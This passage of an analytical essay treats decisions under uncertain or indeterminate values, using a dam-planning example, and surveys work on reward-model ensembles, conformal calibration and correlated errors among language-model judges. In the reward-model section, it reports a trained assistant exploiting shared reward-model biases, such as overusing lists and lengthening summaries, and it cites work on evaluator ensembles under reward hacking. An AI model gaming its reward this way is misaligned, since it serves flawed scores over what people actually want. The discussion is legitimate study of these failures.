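where G₁ and G₂ are the values of the outcomes and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. The values are constants in this formula, and only the answers are random. (A budget can limit the number of mistaken answers, but then the answers are the uncertain quantities.) If the mornings are independent, averaging a hundred answers makes the noise ten times smaller. It does nothing about a misleading question, or about a fact that the person has never heard.

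When language models judge answers in place of people, a large part of their error can be repeatable. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) sorts 23,170 observations by how consistent the judge was. The judges were wrong in 2,014 of them, and in 60% of these cases they met the usual 80% threshold for consistency. Inconsistency was still a useful warning, since the odds of an error were about eight times as high below the threshold.

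Values also vary between people, and this variation has a real sampling distribution. The planners can draw people at random, ask each for a complete list of weights and apply the scenario approach. With 1,375 respondents and a margin large enough for all of them, the planners can be almost certain that the dam breaks the limit for at most 1% of the population. The tolerance ε is now the share of people whose values the dam violates.

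This guarantee concerns people's actual views, and the planners may want more. Everyone surveyed could be wrong about the wetland. People with indeterminate values have no single list to report. The planners also have to decide whose values count, and a national sample may give a different answer from a sample of the valley. The violations also may not be spread randomly across people. In a region of a million people, 1% is 10,000, and these could be the people whose homes the reservoir will flood.

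Some researchers ask language models to answer surveys in people's place because surveying people is expensive. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) compared six models with human answers to 60 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew surveys in 12 countries. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of this shared part was the same in every country. Zerhoudi estimated the constant error from human answers in seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five, which reduced the average error there from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The correction left the disagreement between the models unchanged, so comparing the models with one another could not have revealed the error. Answers from the six models are therefore a poor substitute for a random sample of people.

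### What reward models and calibration sets sample

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Some train an ensemble of several reward models, which differ in their random seeds and sometimes in other ways. This process samples training runs, so a tolerance of 1% would mean that at most 1% of runs with the same data and method would produce a reward model that rejects the decision.

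Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward r explicitly as a random variable and derive a cautious score,

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

In this formula, β sets the degree of caution. The score approaches the ensemble's average when β is very large and its lowest member when β is close to zero. If r has a normal distribution, the score is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Common rules for combining reward models are therefore special cases, each with its own assumption about how r varies. Small ensembles give poor estimates of that variation. With five members, the relative error of the estimated variance is about 71%.

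A larger ensemble would fix this problem, but it would still describe the training procedure. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, its policy converges to the one that is best for the biased average reward. The spread between training runs contains no information about how far that average is from the correct values.

Conformal prediction uses a calibration set, labelled examples kept out of training, to choose how wide a prediction interval must be. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this method to reward models. For each calibration example, they measure how far the interval must widen to include the recorded reward label.

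Suppose there are 99 such examples and the tolerance is 1%. The method widens the interval for a new response by the largest amount that any of the 99 needed. The argument assumes exchangeability, which is the judgement that the order of the 100 examples makes no difference to their joint probability. Under that assumption, the new example is no more likely than any other to need the most widening, so its label falls outside the interval with probability at most 1/100. The argument doesn't require independence or knowledge of the distribution.

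Here ε is the share of new responses whose observed labels fall outside their intervals. If raters consistently reward flattery, the intervals will cover the labels that flattery earns. Exchangeability is also doubtful in use. The calibration examples come from the same distribution as the training data, but Pan and colleagues point out that a language model moves towards responses outside that distribution as it learns. The 99% is an average over responses. Their proof of coverage for each kind of response separately requires independent draws, a reward distribution with a single peak, accurate estimates of that distribution and a calibration set that grows without limit.

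### Do learned value judgements err independently?

An ensemble of reward models would be more useful if its members erred independently around the correct values, because their errors would then mostly cancel. In an early test, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each model five times per task to get 25 reward models per task and size.

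When a single reward model of the largest size picked the best of several summaries, its choice beat a baseline 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining seeds raised this to 90%. But the members shared mistakes, which training amplified. About 8% of the answers in the data for a chat assistant were in list format. After training on the ensemble's scores, the assistant used lists in roughly half of its answers. In another task, the average summary doubled in length. The ensemble did not flag these changes because all its members scored them as improvements.

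Those reward models had the same design and training data, but later studies compared models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

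Factual questions may be a poor guide to values. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on drawing inferences from text and also on choosing the better of two answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied preference judgements, including judgements about safety. Both use a formula for the effective number of independent judges in a panel of k whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

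k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

By this formula, the dam's 200 errors with a correlation of 0.05 are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives comparable correlations for three models that forecast 568 events.

| Study | Panel | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models, 7 families | Inference from text | 0.39 | 2.2 |
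| Kohli | The same 9 | Preferred answer | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | Preferred answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Preferred answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same 3 | Safety preference | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |

In Kohli's inference task, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. People share errors too, though less strongly. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found that the three frontier judges in the table were 91–93% accurate on preferred answers,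 but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as expected under independence.

Choosing more varied judges helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a reason for modest expectations. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

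p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For error rates of 10% and 5%, the probability that both errors occur together is 0.5% under independence and 2.9% with a correlation of 0.36. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 only lowers the probability to 2.2%. In experiments with 15 open-weight models, pairing different model families reduced the correlation by 0.10. Joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the models' internal activity.

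The researchers could measure these correlations because they had an answer key, such as the majority view of 100 annotators. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone are not enough. Suppose that every score is the true quality plus an error. Raise the true quality of a response by any amount and lower every judge's error by the same amount, and the scores do not change. If the error consists of a shared part c and an independent part u for each of J judges, the average score has an error variance of

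Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

while the disagreement between judges depends only on u. A thousand judges can therefore agree closely and all be far from the truth. Detecting c requires an outside standard. An arithmetic problem has one, but the disputed weight of a wetland does not, just as the planners had no known weights with which to test a method of elicitation.

These correlations also compare several judges of one item, whereas the violation bound concerns the errors in 200 different weights. The reward models that favoured long summaries suggest that such errors are dependent too, since one bias can distort the scores of many summaries. But none of these studies measured correlations between errors about different moral concerns, so their figures cannot be used as ρ for the dam.

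### One error across 1,000 decisions

Dependence also matters when the planners repeat their method. Suppose a public body makes 1,000 decisions, each with a violation probability of 1%. The expected number of violations is 10, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the number will be between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. If one error in the value function decides all 1,000 cases, there will be either no violations or 1,000.

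| How the decisions share errors | Average violations | Chance of none | Chance of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate error for each decision | 10 | 0.004% | practically zero |
| Ten independent errors, each deciding 100 cases | 10 | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| One error for all decisions | 10 | 99% | 1%, and then all 1,000 |

Suppose the body sets aside enough money to compensate the victims of 20 violations. If errors are independent, the money covers all the violations more than 99.8% of the time. If there is one shared error, it covers them all 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time 980 violations go uncompensated.

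A body that applies one list of weights to every plan is close to the last row, as is a developer that trains an AI system on a single reward model. If their decisions differ enough, a wrong value function will violate the limit in only some of them, but the error does not average out. The 1% in the last row would be a frequency only if many such bodies drew their value functions at random, and a body with one fixed list has no record of such draws to estimate that frequency from.

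## What does the bound still say when nothing is drawn at random?

The derivation of the violation bound starts with algebra and then brings in probability. The algebra doesn't use a distribution, so it applies unchanged to value functions.

### The guarantee that survives

With a budget of 46, the dam stays within the limit under exactly those lists of weights whose scaled errors sum to at most 46. An error is negative if the harm matters less than the planners thought. Suppose a critic's list puts 60 weights at their worst values, 20 at their best and the rest at their nominal values. The errors sum to 40, so the dam stays within the limit under the critic's weights too. Anyone who disputes the weights can propose a list, and the planners can check it by adding up the errors.

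If values are unknown, the dam meets the limit as long as the errors in the correct list sum to at most 46. If values are indeterminate, no list is correct, but a plan may still meet the limit under every admissible list, in which case it definitely meets the limit.

Only a budget of 200 covers every admissible list. The planners used the violation bound to justify leaving some lists unprotected, and they now need a different justification.

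### Worst cases over a set of reward functions

Sequences of decisions allow a similar guarantee. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, considers an agent that moves between states and collects a reward at each step. The agent knows how its actions affect the next state, but knows only that the reward function r belongs to some set. It looks for the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, with the best worst case:

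maximize over π: the minimum, over all r in the set, of V(π, r).

Here V is the expected total reward, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. The problem contains no distribution over reward functions.

It is also fairly easy to solve. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, and V is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so V is linear in r. If the set contains finitely many reward functions, or has flat sides, ordinary linear programming finds the best policy. Bertsimas and colleagues describe the general method, which turns a worst-case goal into a constraint. Here that means adding a variable t, requiring the total reward to be at least t under every function in the set, and maximizing t.

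Linearity also helps when values are indeterminate. The total reward under a mixture of two value functions lies between the totals under each, so adding mixtures to the set never changes the worst case. But adding nine mixtures to a set of two value functions raised the share of functions that the dam violated from one half to 10 out of 11.

Grand-Clément's simplest example has one state and two actions, A and B. The function r₁ gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, and r₂ does the opposite. An agent that chooses A with probability x has an expected reward per step of x under r₁ and 1 − x under r₂. The worst case is the smaller of these, and it is highest at x = 1/2.

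With γ = 0.9, this policy earns a total of 5. An agent that could see its first reward would learn which function was correct and could earn 9.5. Grand-Clément's standard model does not let the agent see its rewards. That assumption fits the dam example, because flooding a wetland does not reveal how much the wetland mattered.

The worst case must also be the worst for the plan as a whole. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an unknown number t between 0 and 1 affects the rewards in two states. In the first state, the better action gives a reward of 1 − t. In the second, the agent chooses between a safe action that gives 0 and a risky one that gives 2t − 1. An agent that starts in the second state should always choose the safe action, since t could be 0. But if it is equally likely to start in either state, it should take the risky action half the time. This raises the worst-case average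 from 0 to 0.25, because a change in t that lowers the reward in one state raises it in the other. Planners who protected each region of the valley separately would miss these offsets.

The uncertain rewards can depend on one another in any way, so the planners could use a set that excludes incoherent lists of weights, such as any that rank a pond above the wetland that contains it. Uncertainty about how actions lead to states is harder to handle, and the usual methods require it to be specified separately for each state.

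Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, extend worst-case training to goals that are not sums of rewards, such as exploring widely. The set of goals they consider contains every goal within a distance d₀ of an estimated one. The user chooses d₀ and how to measure distance, without assigning probabilities to the goals. They also show that a limit on harm is a special case. In this case, an opponent chooses the penalty for each unit of harm above the limit. The opponent's best choice is zero if the agent stays below the limit, and the largest penalty in the set if the agent exceeds it. If that largest penalty is high enough, the best policy against this opponent is the best policy that keeps the limit.

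### The need for a common scale

In standard utility theory, a utility function has no fixed scale or origin, because multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. Grand-Clément points out that neither changes the best policy for a single reward function.

With two reward functions, both steps matter. In the example with actions A and B, if we multiply r₂ by 10, the agent earns x under r₁ and 10(1 − x) under r₂. The worst case is highest at x = 10/11, so the agent chooses A 91% of the time instead of 50%. If we instead add 1 to both rewards in r₂, the agent earns 2 − x under r₂, which is never less than x, so it always chooses A. In both cases r₂ represents the same preferences as before.

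Rescaling also changes what counts as a large deviation. Suppose a smaller dam displaces five households and drains five ponds, and the limit on total disvalue is 100. The nominal weights are 10 for a household and 4 for a pond, each with a half-width of 2. A rival value function gives them weights of 15 and 9:

| Value function | Household | Pond | Scaled errors | Total disvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
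| Nominal | 10 | 4 | 0 and 0 | 70 |
| Rival | 15 | 9 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 120 |
| Rival, multiplied by 2/3 | 10 | 6 | 0 and 1 | 80 |

The last two rows rank all plans the same way but use different scales. On one scale, no budget set contains the rival, and the dam violates the limit. On the other, a budget of 1 covers the rival, and the dam satisfies it.

Preference robust optimization protects decisions against the worst utility function that fits what is known of a person's preferences. Researchers in the field often set the utility scale by convention, giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) explicitly assumes this normalization, and *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) states that it does not affect the preferences. That is true of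 each function separately, but how two functions compare depends on which outcomes are assigned 0 and 1. Suppose Ann values every dollar equally, while Bob values the first 100 dollars equally and any further dollars not at all. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 dollars, their utility functions are identical. If it runs from 0 to 1,000 dollars, the first 100 dollars have a utility of 0.1 for Ann and 1 for Bob.

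Moral philosophers face the same problem when they compare rival theories. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* reviews Ted Lockhart's proposal to treat the highest value in any choice as equal across theories, and likewise the lowest. The exchange rate between two theories then changes from one choice to the next. Andrew Sepielli showed that someone who follows this rule may have to choose a course of action that every theory under consideration ranks below some alternative.

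Tarsney's own solution uses what the theories have in common. Suppose someone is sure that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is too. A unit of pleasure can serve as the common measure if both theories agree on how much value pleasure has, not just that it has some.

Valuing gambles in money also keeps the choice of utility scale from affecting the result. *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (2022) describes a criterion based on the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person considers as good as a given gamble. The decision-maker uses the lowest certainty equivalent over the set of utility functions. Rescaling a utility function does not change its certainty equivalent.

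The planners could similarly measure every harm in displaced households. This works well if they are certain how much a displaced household matters. If they are not, they divide every other weight by an uncertain number, which gives all those weights a shared source of error.

### Nominal values, half-widths and separate concerns

Worst-case optimization needs only a set of value functions on a common scale. A budget also needs a nominal value function, a half-width for each weight and a list of separate concerns to count.

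In *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compute a nominal utility function without a prior distribution. They ask a person to choose between pairs of lotteries, and each answer rules out some utility functions. They then take the analytic centre of those that remain, which is the point with the largest product of distances to the boundaries. They also let the limits on either side of this centre differ, so a weight could be up to 1 unit too high but up to 5 units too low.

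The analytic centre depends on how the modeller describes the set. For a number x between 0 and 1, the centre is the value that maximises the product x(1 − x), which is 1/2. If the modeller lists the lower limit twice, the product becomes x²(1 − x) and the centre moves to 2/3, although the set is the same. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person has one true utility function, so the centre can be a good or bad estimate of it. If values are indeterminate, there is no true function to estimate, and the nominal list is only a point of reference.

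Dividing the harms into concerns raises a similar problem. For a tolerance of 1%, merging the 200 concerns into 100 pairs increases the margin that the binomial bound requires by more than 40%. With random errors, the right list depends on whether the two errors in each pair vary together, but if nobody draws the weights, no such fact settles whether a meadow and its flowers are one concern or two.

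### The bound as a count

The binomial bound has a meaning that doesn't involve probability. With ten equally important concerns, a budget of 8, and each weight at one end of its range, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. In one of them, all ten errors are harmful, so they sum to 10 and the plan breaks the limit. In ten others, nine errors are harmful and one is not, so the sum is exactly 8 and the plan stays just within the limit. The bound is the share of patterns that reach or exceed the limit, which is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. It is also the probability of reaching the limit if ten fair coin flips decide which end each weight takes.

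This count supports approving the plan only if the patterns deserve equal weight, and there are reasons to doubt that. In the pattern that breaks the limit, all ten harms matter more than the planners thought. A critic who thinks the planners undervalue nature in general may believe this. Many of the other patterns combine judgements that hardly anyone would defend, such as giving trout the highest possible weight and salmon the lowest.

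The count also depends on which lists the planners include:

| Lists of ten weights | Share that breaks the limit |
|---|---|
| Each weight at its lowest or highest value | 1 in 1,024 |
| Each weight at its lowest, nominal or highest value | 11 in 59,049, or about 1 in 5,400 |
| Each weight anywhere in its range, measured by volume | 1 in 3,628,800 |
| All ten weights off by the same fraction of their half-widths | 1 in 10 |

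The range of each weight and the budget are the same in every row.

### Describing the same values differently

Even if the planners agree on which value functions to include, the share of them under which the dam breaks the limit can depend on how the planners describe them. Suppose the wetland matters at least as much as the village and at most four times as much, and the dam breaks the limit if the wetland matters more than 2.5 times as much. If the planners spread weight evenly over the ratio of wetland to village, from 1 to 4, the value functions under which the dam breaks the limit get half of the weight.

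They could instead use the ratio of village to wetland, which runs from 0.25 to 1. The dam breaks the limit when this ratio is below 0.4, so the share is now (0.4 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. Both descriptions cover the same value functions. Spreading the weight evenly over the logarithm of the ratio gives 34% under either description, but the planners would need a reason to prefer logarithms.

The choice affects the size of the margin. With a tolerance of 10%, the planners must protect against wetland-to-village ratios of up to 3.7 if they use the first description, but only up to about 3.1 if they use its inverse. The choice also affects the nominal value if they set it at the middle of the range. The midpoint of the first range is 2.5, while the midpoint of the inverse range is 0.625, which corresponds to a wetland-to-village ratio of 1.6.

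### Probability as importance

The planners may reply that they never meant to count value functions equally. They can weight some more than others and let the tolerance limit the total weight of those the plan violates. The theory of the scenario approach permits this. In *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) explain that the probability distribution sometimes measures how likely different situations are, and sometimes only the "relative importance" the designer gives them.

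On this reading, the planners can choose a distribution over lists of weights, have a computer draw 1,375 lists from it and set a margin that covers them all. They don't need a natural process that produces value functions. The theorem applies in full because the computer's draws are independent. With a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, the lists that the dam violates have a total probability of at most 1%. The confidence level is the probability, over the computer's draws, that this bound holds. The 1% refers only to the distribution that the planners chose.

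Campi and colleagues use the method to design a controller that reduces noise in a system with four uncertain coefficients. Two numbers, each between −1/3 and 1/3, determine all four. They draw 5,206 pairs of these numbers uniformly and find a controller that keeps the output variance at or below 1.16 for at least 99% of the possible systems.

That 1% is a share of the pairs of numbers. One of the coefficients is 1 plus the square of one of the numbers, so it lies between 1 and about 1.11. Because of the squaring, half of the draws fall in the lowest quarter of the coefficient's range. If Campi and colleagues had drawn the coefficient uniformly, "1% of systems" would have meant something else. An engineer may be able to choose between these distributions by measuring real systems, but the planners cannot find out by measurement how important each value function is.

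The violation bound is more restrictive than the scenario approach because the weights must satisfy the bound's assumptions. Independence now means that the weight of a complete list is the product of the weights of its entries. With ten concerns and symmetric errors, the lists in which every harm matters more than its nominal weight together get at most 1/1,024 of the total. Planners who think the critic's general view deserves 5% of the weight can assign it that much in the scenario approach, but not under the bound.

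### Degrees of truth

If values are indeterminate, the philosophy of vagueness offers a more developed account of such weights. The word "bald" is vague because our use of it does not settle exactly how little hair a bald person has. People could make it precise in many admissible ways, which philosophers call precisifications or sharpenings. Under supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if false on every sharpening, and indeterminate otherwise.

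David Lewis, Hans Kamp and Dorothy Edgington developed the idea that truth of this kind comes in degrees. Williams (2010) explains in *Degree supervaluational logic* that they had different aims. Lewis and Kamp wanted to analyse comparatives such as "balder", while Edgington wanted to resolve the sorites paradox, in which a man loses one hair at a time and no single loss seems to make him bald. Edgington did not adopt the whole framework.

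In the version Williams considers, a sentence that is true on 90% of the sharpenings is determinate to degree 0.9. This is straightforward when there are finitely many sharpenings. With infinitely many, someone has to supply a measure of how large each group of sharpenings is, and Williams is agnostic about whether a privileged way of counting exists. The planners have infinitely many sharpenings, because each of their weights can take any value in its range.

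In *Quantitative supervaluationism*, Iacona and Iaquinto (2025) let some precisifications be more admissible than others. A sentence's degree of truth is the total weight of the precisifications on which it is true, and these degrees obey the laws of probability. The framework requires a countable set of precisifications, which they think is enough to capture the relevant distinctions. The planners could meet this condition by rounding their weights, but in the example with ten concerns, allowing three values per weight instead of two changed the count fivefold.

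Suppose value functions with 99% of the weight place the dam within the limit. Then "the dam is within the limit" is true to degree 0.99. This does not mean there is a 1% chance of something going wrong, because further inquiry would not reveal which value function was correct. The figure also does not show how far the dam exceeds the limit under the remaining 1%.

The conclusion of a valid argument can be much less true than any of its premises. Its shortfall from full truth is at most the sum of the premises' shortfalls. If the dam has to satisfy ten constraints and each holds to degree 0.99, "the dam satisfies all ten" is true to a degree of at least 0.9. With 100 such constraints, the degree could be zero, because each constraint could fail under a different 1% of the admissible value functions, by weight, so that the dam would not satisfy all 100 under any of them.

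Iacona and Iaquinto offer a separate reading for unknown values, which distinguishes a sentence's degree of truth from its credibility, or how far a rational person should accept it. If one precisification is correct but nobody knows which, a highly credible sentence may still be false. The weights then represent the planners' opinion, and the planners need a reason to hold it.

### From degrees to decisions

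Even if the planners accept the degree of 0.99, it is not clear that they should build the dam. Williams compares two views of how people should respond to indeterminacy. On one, credence should match the degree of determinacy, so the planners should be 99% confident that the dam keeps the limit and could treat the remaining 1% like an ordinary risk. On the other, Hartry Field's, someone who believes a claim is indeterminate should reject both the claim and its negation. Planners who follow Field would not be confident that the dam keeps the limit, even with a degree of 0.99.

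Someone must also choose the weights, and in the earlier example with two value functions, the whole decision depends on that choice. The dam breaks the limit under A but not under B, so at a tolerance of 1%, it passes if A has 1% of the weight and fails if A has 2%.

Williams mentions some possible sources for the measure. If the future is open, the measure could be the objective chance of each possible history. For a vague word, it could depend on how well a group of sharpenings fits the facts that give the word its meaning. Value functions might similarly be weighted by how well they fit a person's choices or considered judgements. But the planners would still have to decide how much weight to give each degree of fit, and people who expect to lose their homes may not accept that decision.

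Weatherson (2005), in *True, Truer, Truest*, rejects such numbers altogether. Weatherson accepts that some sentences are truer than others, but denies that every pair of sentences can be compared this way. If some pairs cannot be compared, real numbers cannot represent the order, because any two real numbers can be compared.

One of Weatherson's arguments starts from a claim that is neither fully true nor fully false, such as "the dam keeps the limit". If all sentences were comparable, either the claim would be at least as true as its negation, or the negation would be at least as true as the claim. Suppose the first. Weatherson assumes that if both parts of a conjunction are at least as true as some sentence, the conjunction is too. The contradiction "the dam keeps the limit and does not keep it" would then be at least as true as the negation. But contradictions are completely false, so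 the negation would be completely false and the claim completely true, which contradicts the starting point. The same reasoning applies if the negation is at least as true as the claim.

Defenders of numerical degrees can reject the assumption about conjunctions. On Iacona and Iaquinto's theory, "he is awake" and "he is asleep" can each be half true of someone who is drifting off, while "he is awake and he is asleep" is not true to any degree. Probabilities behave the same way, so this argument does not rule out a probability-like measure.

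Weatherson's other argument is that the boundary between clear and unclear cases is itself vague, so any exact number for a sentence would be inappropriate. This is harder to answer for values. The planners' half-widths are rough judgements about which value functions are admissible, so a figure of 99% would be more exact than the set it describes.

Elizabeth Harman pointed out a problem with Weatherson's view. Suppose France is barely a borderline case of a hexagon, while George Washington is very nearly a clear case of an honest man. It seems truer to call Washington honest than to call France hexagonal. But if people can make "honest" and "hexagonal" precise independently, Weatherson's theory implies that the two sentences are not comparable, a result Weatherson accepts.

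The planners can still make some comparisons without numbers. As a rough guide, Weatherson suggests that one sentence is truer than another if it is true on every admissible precisification on which the other is true, and on some others as well. By this standard, a dam with a margin of 60 units is better protected than the same dam with a margin of 46, because it keeps the limit under every value function that the smaller margin does, and under some others. But if one plan spares the wetland and another spares the village, each may keep the limit under value functions where the other breaks it. The planners then cannot say which plan is better protected, and they have no scale on which to set a tolerance of 1%.

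## Can subjective probability replace the sampling distribution?

The proof of the violation bound works for any numbers that obey the laws of probability, so it applies to a person's credences as well as to frequencies, provided the credences obey those laws. Suppose that values are unknown and a planner judges the 200 errors to be independent and symmetric about zero. With a budget of 46, the binomial bound then limits the planner's credence in a violation to at most 0.07%, even if the weights were not drawn from any distribution.

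Read this way, the bound is a theorem about coherence. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, and de Finetti showed that anyone with incoherent credences would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a planner makes the two judgements above and would also pay five cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the dam breaks the limit. The planner is then incoherent and has to change something, but the theorem doesn't determine what. The planner could offer less for the ticket or give up the assumption of independence.

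### What independence commits a planner to

Errors are independent for a planner if learning some of them would not change the planner's credences about the rest. Suppose an argument convinces the planners that they set the weight of the wetland too low. If the errors are independent, this must not make them more confident that they also set the weight of the river too low. Even if a review settled 199 of the weights and found every one too low, they would still have to give even odds that the last one was too low. Hardly anyone would do that, because most people would suspect a common cause long before the review ended.

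Exchangeability, which conformal prediction also relies on, is a weaker judgement. Here it means a planner's credence in a pattern of harmful and harmless errors depends on how many are harmful, not which ones. This suits planners who see no reason to treat any concern differently from the others.

De Finetti's theorem connects the two judgements by showing that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first picked a distribution at random and then drew every error independently from it (as stated in Barber, 2024, *Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for weighted sums of exchangeable random variables*). If each error is +1 or −1, this amounts to flipping one coin repeatedly without knowing its bias. One error is informative about the next because the planner is uncertain about the bias.

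The theorem requires the 200 concerns to be extendable, meaning that the planner could regard them as the start of an endless exchangeable list. A planner who is certain that exactly 100 of the 200 weights are too low, but has no idea which, has exchangeable credences that no mixture of coins can reproduce, because each harmful error found makes the next one less likely. Barber also cites finite versions of the theorem, in which a mixture is a good approximation if the full list is much longer than the part in use.

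### A small credence in a shared tilt

Suppose a planner has 90% credence that the errors behave like 200 fair coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The planner gives 5% credence to a shared mean error, or tilt, of +0.3, perhaps because the agency tends to underrate harm, and 5% to a tilt of −0.3. Under the harmful tilt, each weight independently has a 65% chance of being at its harmful end.

The suspicion barely shows in the probabilities for single weights or pairs. Each error on its own is still equally likely to go either way, and the correlation between any two is only 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. Learning that one weight is at its harmful end raises the planner's credence that another is too from 50% to 50.45%.

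For the dam as a whole, it matters a great deal. A budget of 33.9 was enough for a tolerance of 1% with independent errors. The dam now breaks the limit with a probability of about 1% if there is no tilt, 98% under the harmful tilt, and practically zero under the harmless one. The planner's credence in a violation is therefore

0.90 × 1% + 0.05 × 98% + 0.05 × 0% ≈ 6%.

To bring this down to 1%, the budget has to be large enough that the dam fails only 20% of the time under the harmful tilt. Under that tilt, the errors sum to 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 13.5, so the budget has to be about 60 + 0.84 × 13.5, or 71.

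For n weights, the same calculation gives roughly 0.3n + 0.8√n. The required budget now grows in proportion to n:

| Number of weights | Budget if errors are independent | Budget with a 5% credence in a harmful tilt | The latter as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 34 | 71 | 36% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 636 | 32% |
| 20,000 | about 330 | about 6,110 | 31% |

The required budget depends heavily on whether the credence in a harmful tilt is above or below the tolerance. With 2,000 weights, a planner with 0.5% credence in each of the two tilts needs a budget of about 115, while one with 1.5% credence in each needs about 580. Few people could tell by introspection whether their credence is 0.5% or 1.5%.

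Evidence about some weights can change these credences quickly. If the planners settled 20 of the weights and found 15 at their harmful ends, their credence in the harmful tilt would rise from 5% to 32%. Under independence, they would learn nothing about the other 180 weights from the same finding.

Barber proves a bound that needs exchangeability but not independence. Let dⱼ be the most that the error in weight j can add to total disvalue, as before, and let η̄ be the average of the n errors. If the errors lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

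d₁η₁ + … + dₙηₙ < (d₁ + … + dₙ) × η̄ + √(2 ln(1/δ) × (d₁² + … + dₙ²)).

In the earlier plan, 100 concerns can each add one unit and 100 others can each add a tenth of a unit. For δ = 1%, the last term is 30.5 units and the first is 110 times the average error. Exchangeability does not rule out an average error of 0.3, which would add 33 units. When every concern counts equally, as in the original dam, the sum is 200 times the average error, so the bound is true but not useful.

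A plan that does good as well as harm is better protected against errors shared by all the valuations. Suppose the dam worsens 100 concerns by one unit each and relieves 100 others, such as floods downstream, by the same amount. If the planners underrate all 200 concerns alike, the errors cancel. Barber's slightly looser bound for this case gives a budget of 43.5 for a tolerance of 1%, whatever the planner believes about the average error. But the bound applies only if the planner regards the errors about harms and benefits as exchangeable with each other. That may not be reasonable for an agency that likes building dams, because it might underrate only the harms.

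### Data that leave the prior unchanged

A planner's 5% could in principle come from evidence, but the evidence about values has gaps that no amount of it will fill. Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, work out what happens to Bayesian credences in such cases. They split what is unknown into a quantity φ, which the data reveal, and the quantity of interest θ, which φ only confines to a range called the identified set. The posterior credence that θ lies in some region T is

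P(θ in T | data) = the average of P(θ in T | φ), weighted by the posterior for φ.

More data sharpen the weights in this average. They never change P(θ in T | φ), the prior opinion about θ for a given φ, because once φ is fixed, the data are equally likely under every θ.

In the floodgate example, the operator's behaviour shows that the two floods cost 5 units on average. If neither cost is negative, the wetland flood costs between 0 and 10. If a planner starts with credence spread evenly over that range, unlimited data will leave them with a 90% credible interval (one that holds 90% of the posterior credence) from 0.5 to 9.5. If the true cost is 9.8, this interval misses it every time. Frequentist confidence sets must cover each possible true value in at least 90% of samples, so they extend a little beyond the identified set to allow for error in estimating φ. Moon and Schorfheide note that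 in ordinary problems the two kinds of interval coincide in large samples.

Suppose the dam breaks the limit if the loss from flooding the wetland exceeds 9.5. The planner, whose credence is evenly spread, gives this a probability of 5%. A colleague whose credence peaks at 5 and falls in a straight line to zero at both ends of the range gives it 0.5%. With a tolerance of 1%, the planner rejects the dam and the colleague approves it. Observing the operator would not bring them closer to agreement, however long they did it.

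A subjectivist can accept all of this. The interval expresses an opinion, and a planner who holds that opinion expects such intervals to be right 90% of the time, averaged over the prior. A different kind of evidence, such as a direct comparison of the two floods, could still change that opinion. This is a fair defence of the planner's coherence, but the valley's residents are entitled to a different prior, and the planner has no data to persuade them.

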